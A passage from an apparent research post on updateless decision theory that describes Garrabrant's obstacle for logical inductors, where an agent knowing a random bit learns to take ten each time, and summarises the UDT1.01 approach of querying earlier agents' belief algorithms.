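Garrabrant's second obstacle is a similar problem for logical inductors. The agent knows a random bit that a powerful predictor doesn't know, and it takes either a five or a ten. It gets the amount it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that it takes the five when the bit is 0. The best policy takes the five on 0 and the ten on 1, for an average of (5 + 110)/2 = 57.50. But once the agent knows that the bit is 0, the prediction no longer affects its payoff, and if the bit is 1, it can't change what it would have done on 0. It therefore learns to take the ten every time and gets 10. A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and choose a policy from there, but a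 logical inductor has no such prior, because its later prices don't come from conditioning its earlier ones.

*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* instead lets a later agent query an earlier one. The earlier agent's beliefs are an algorithm that is allowed more time for later digits. If the algorithm has enough time to calculate the digit that determines the coin flip, the earlier agent already knows how the coin landed and has no reason to pay.
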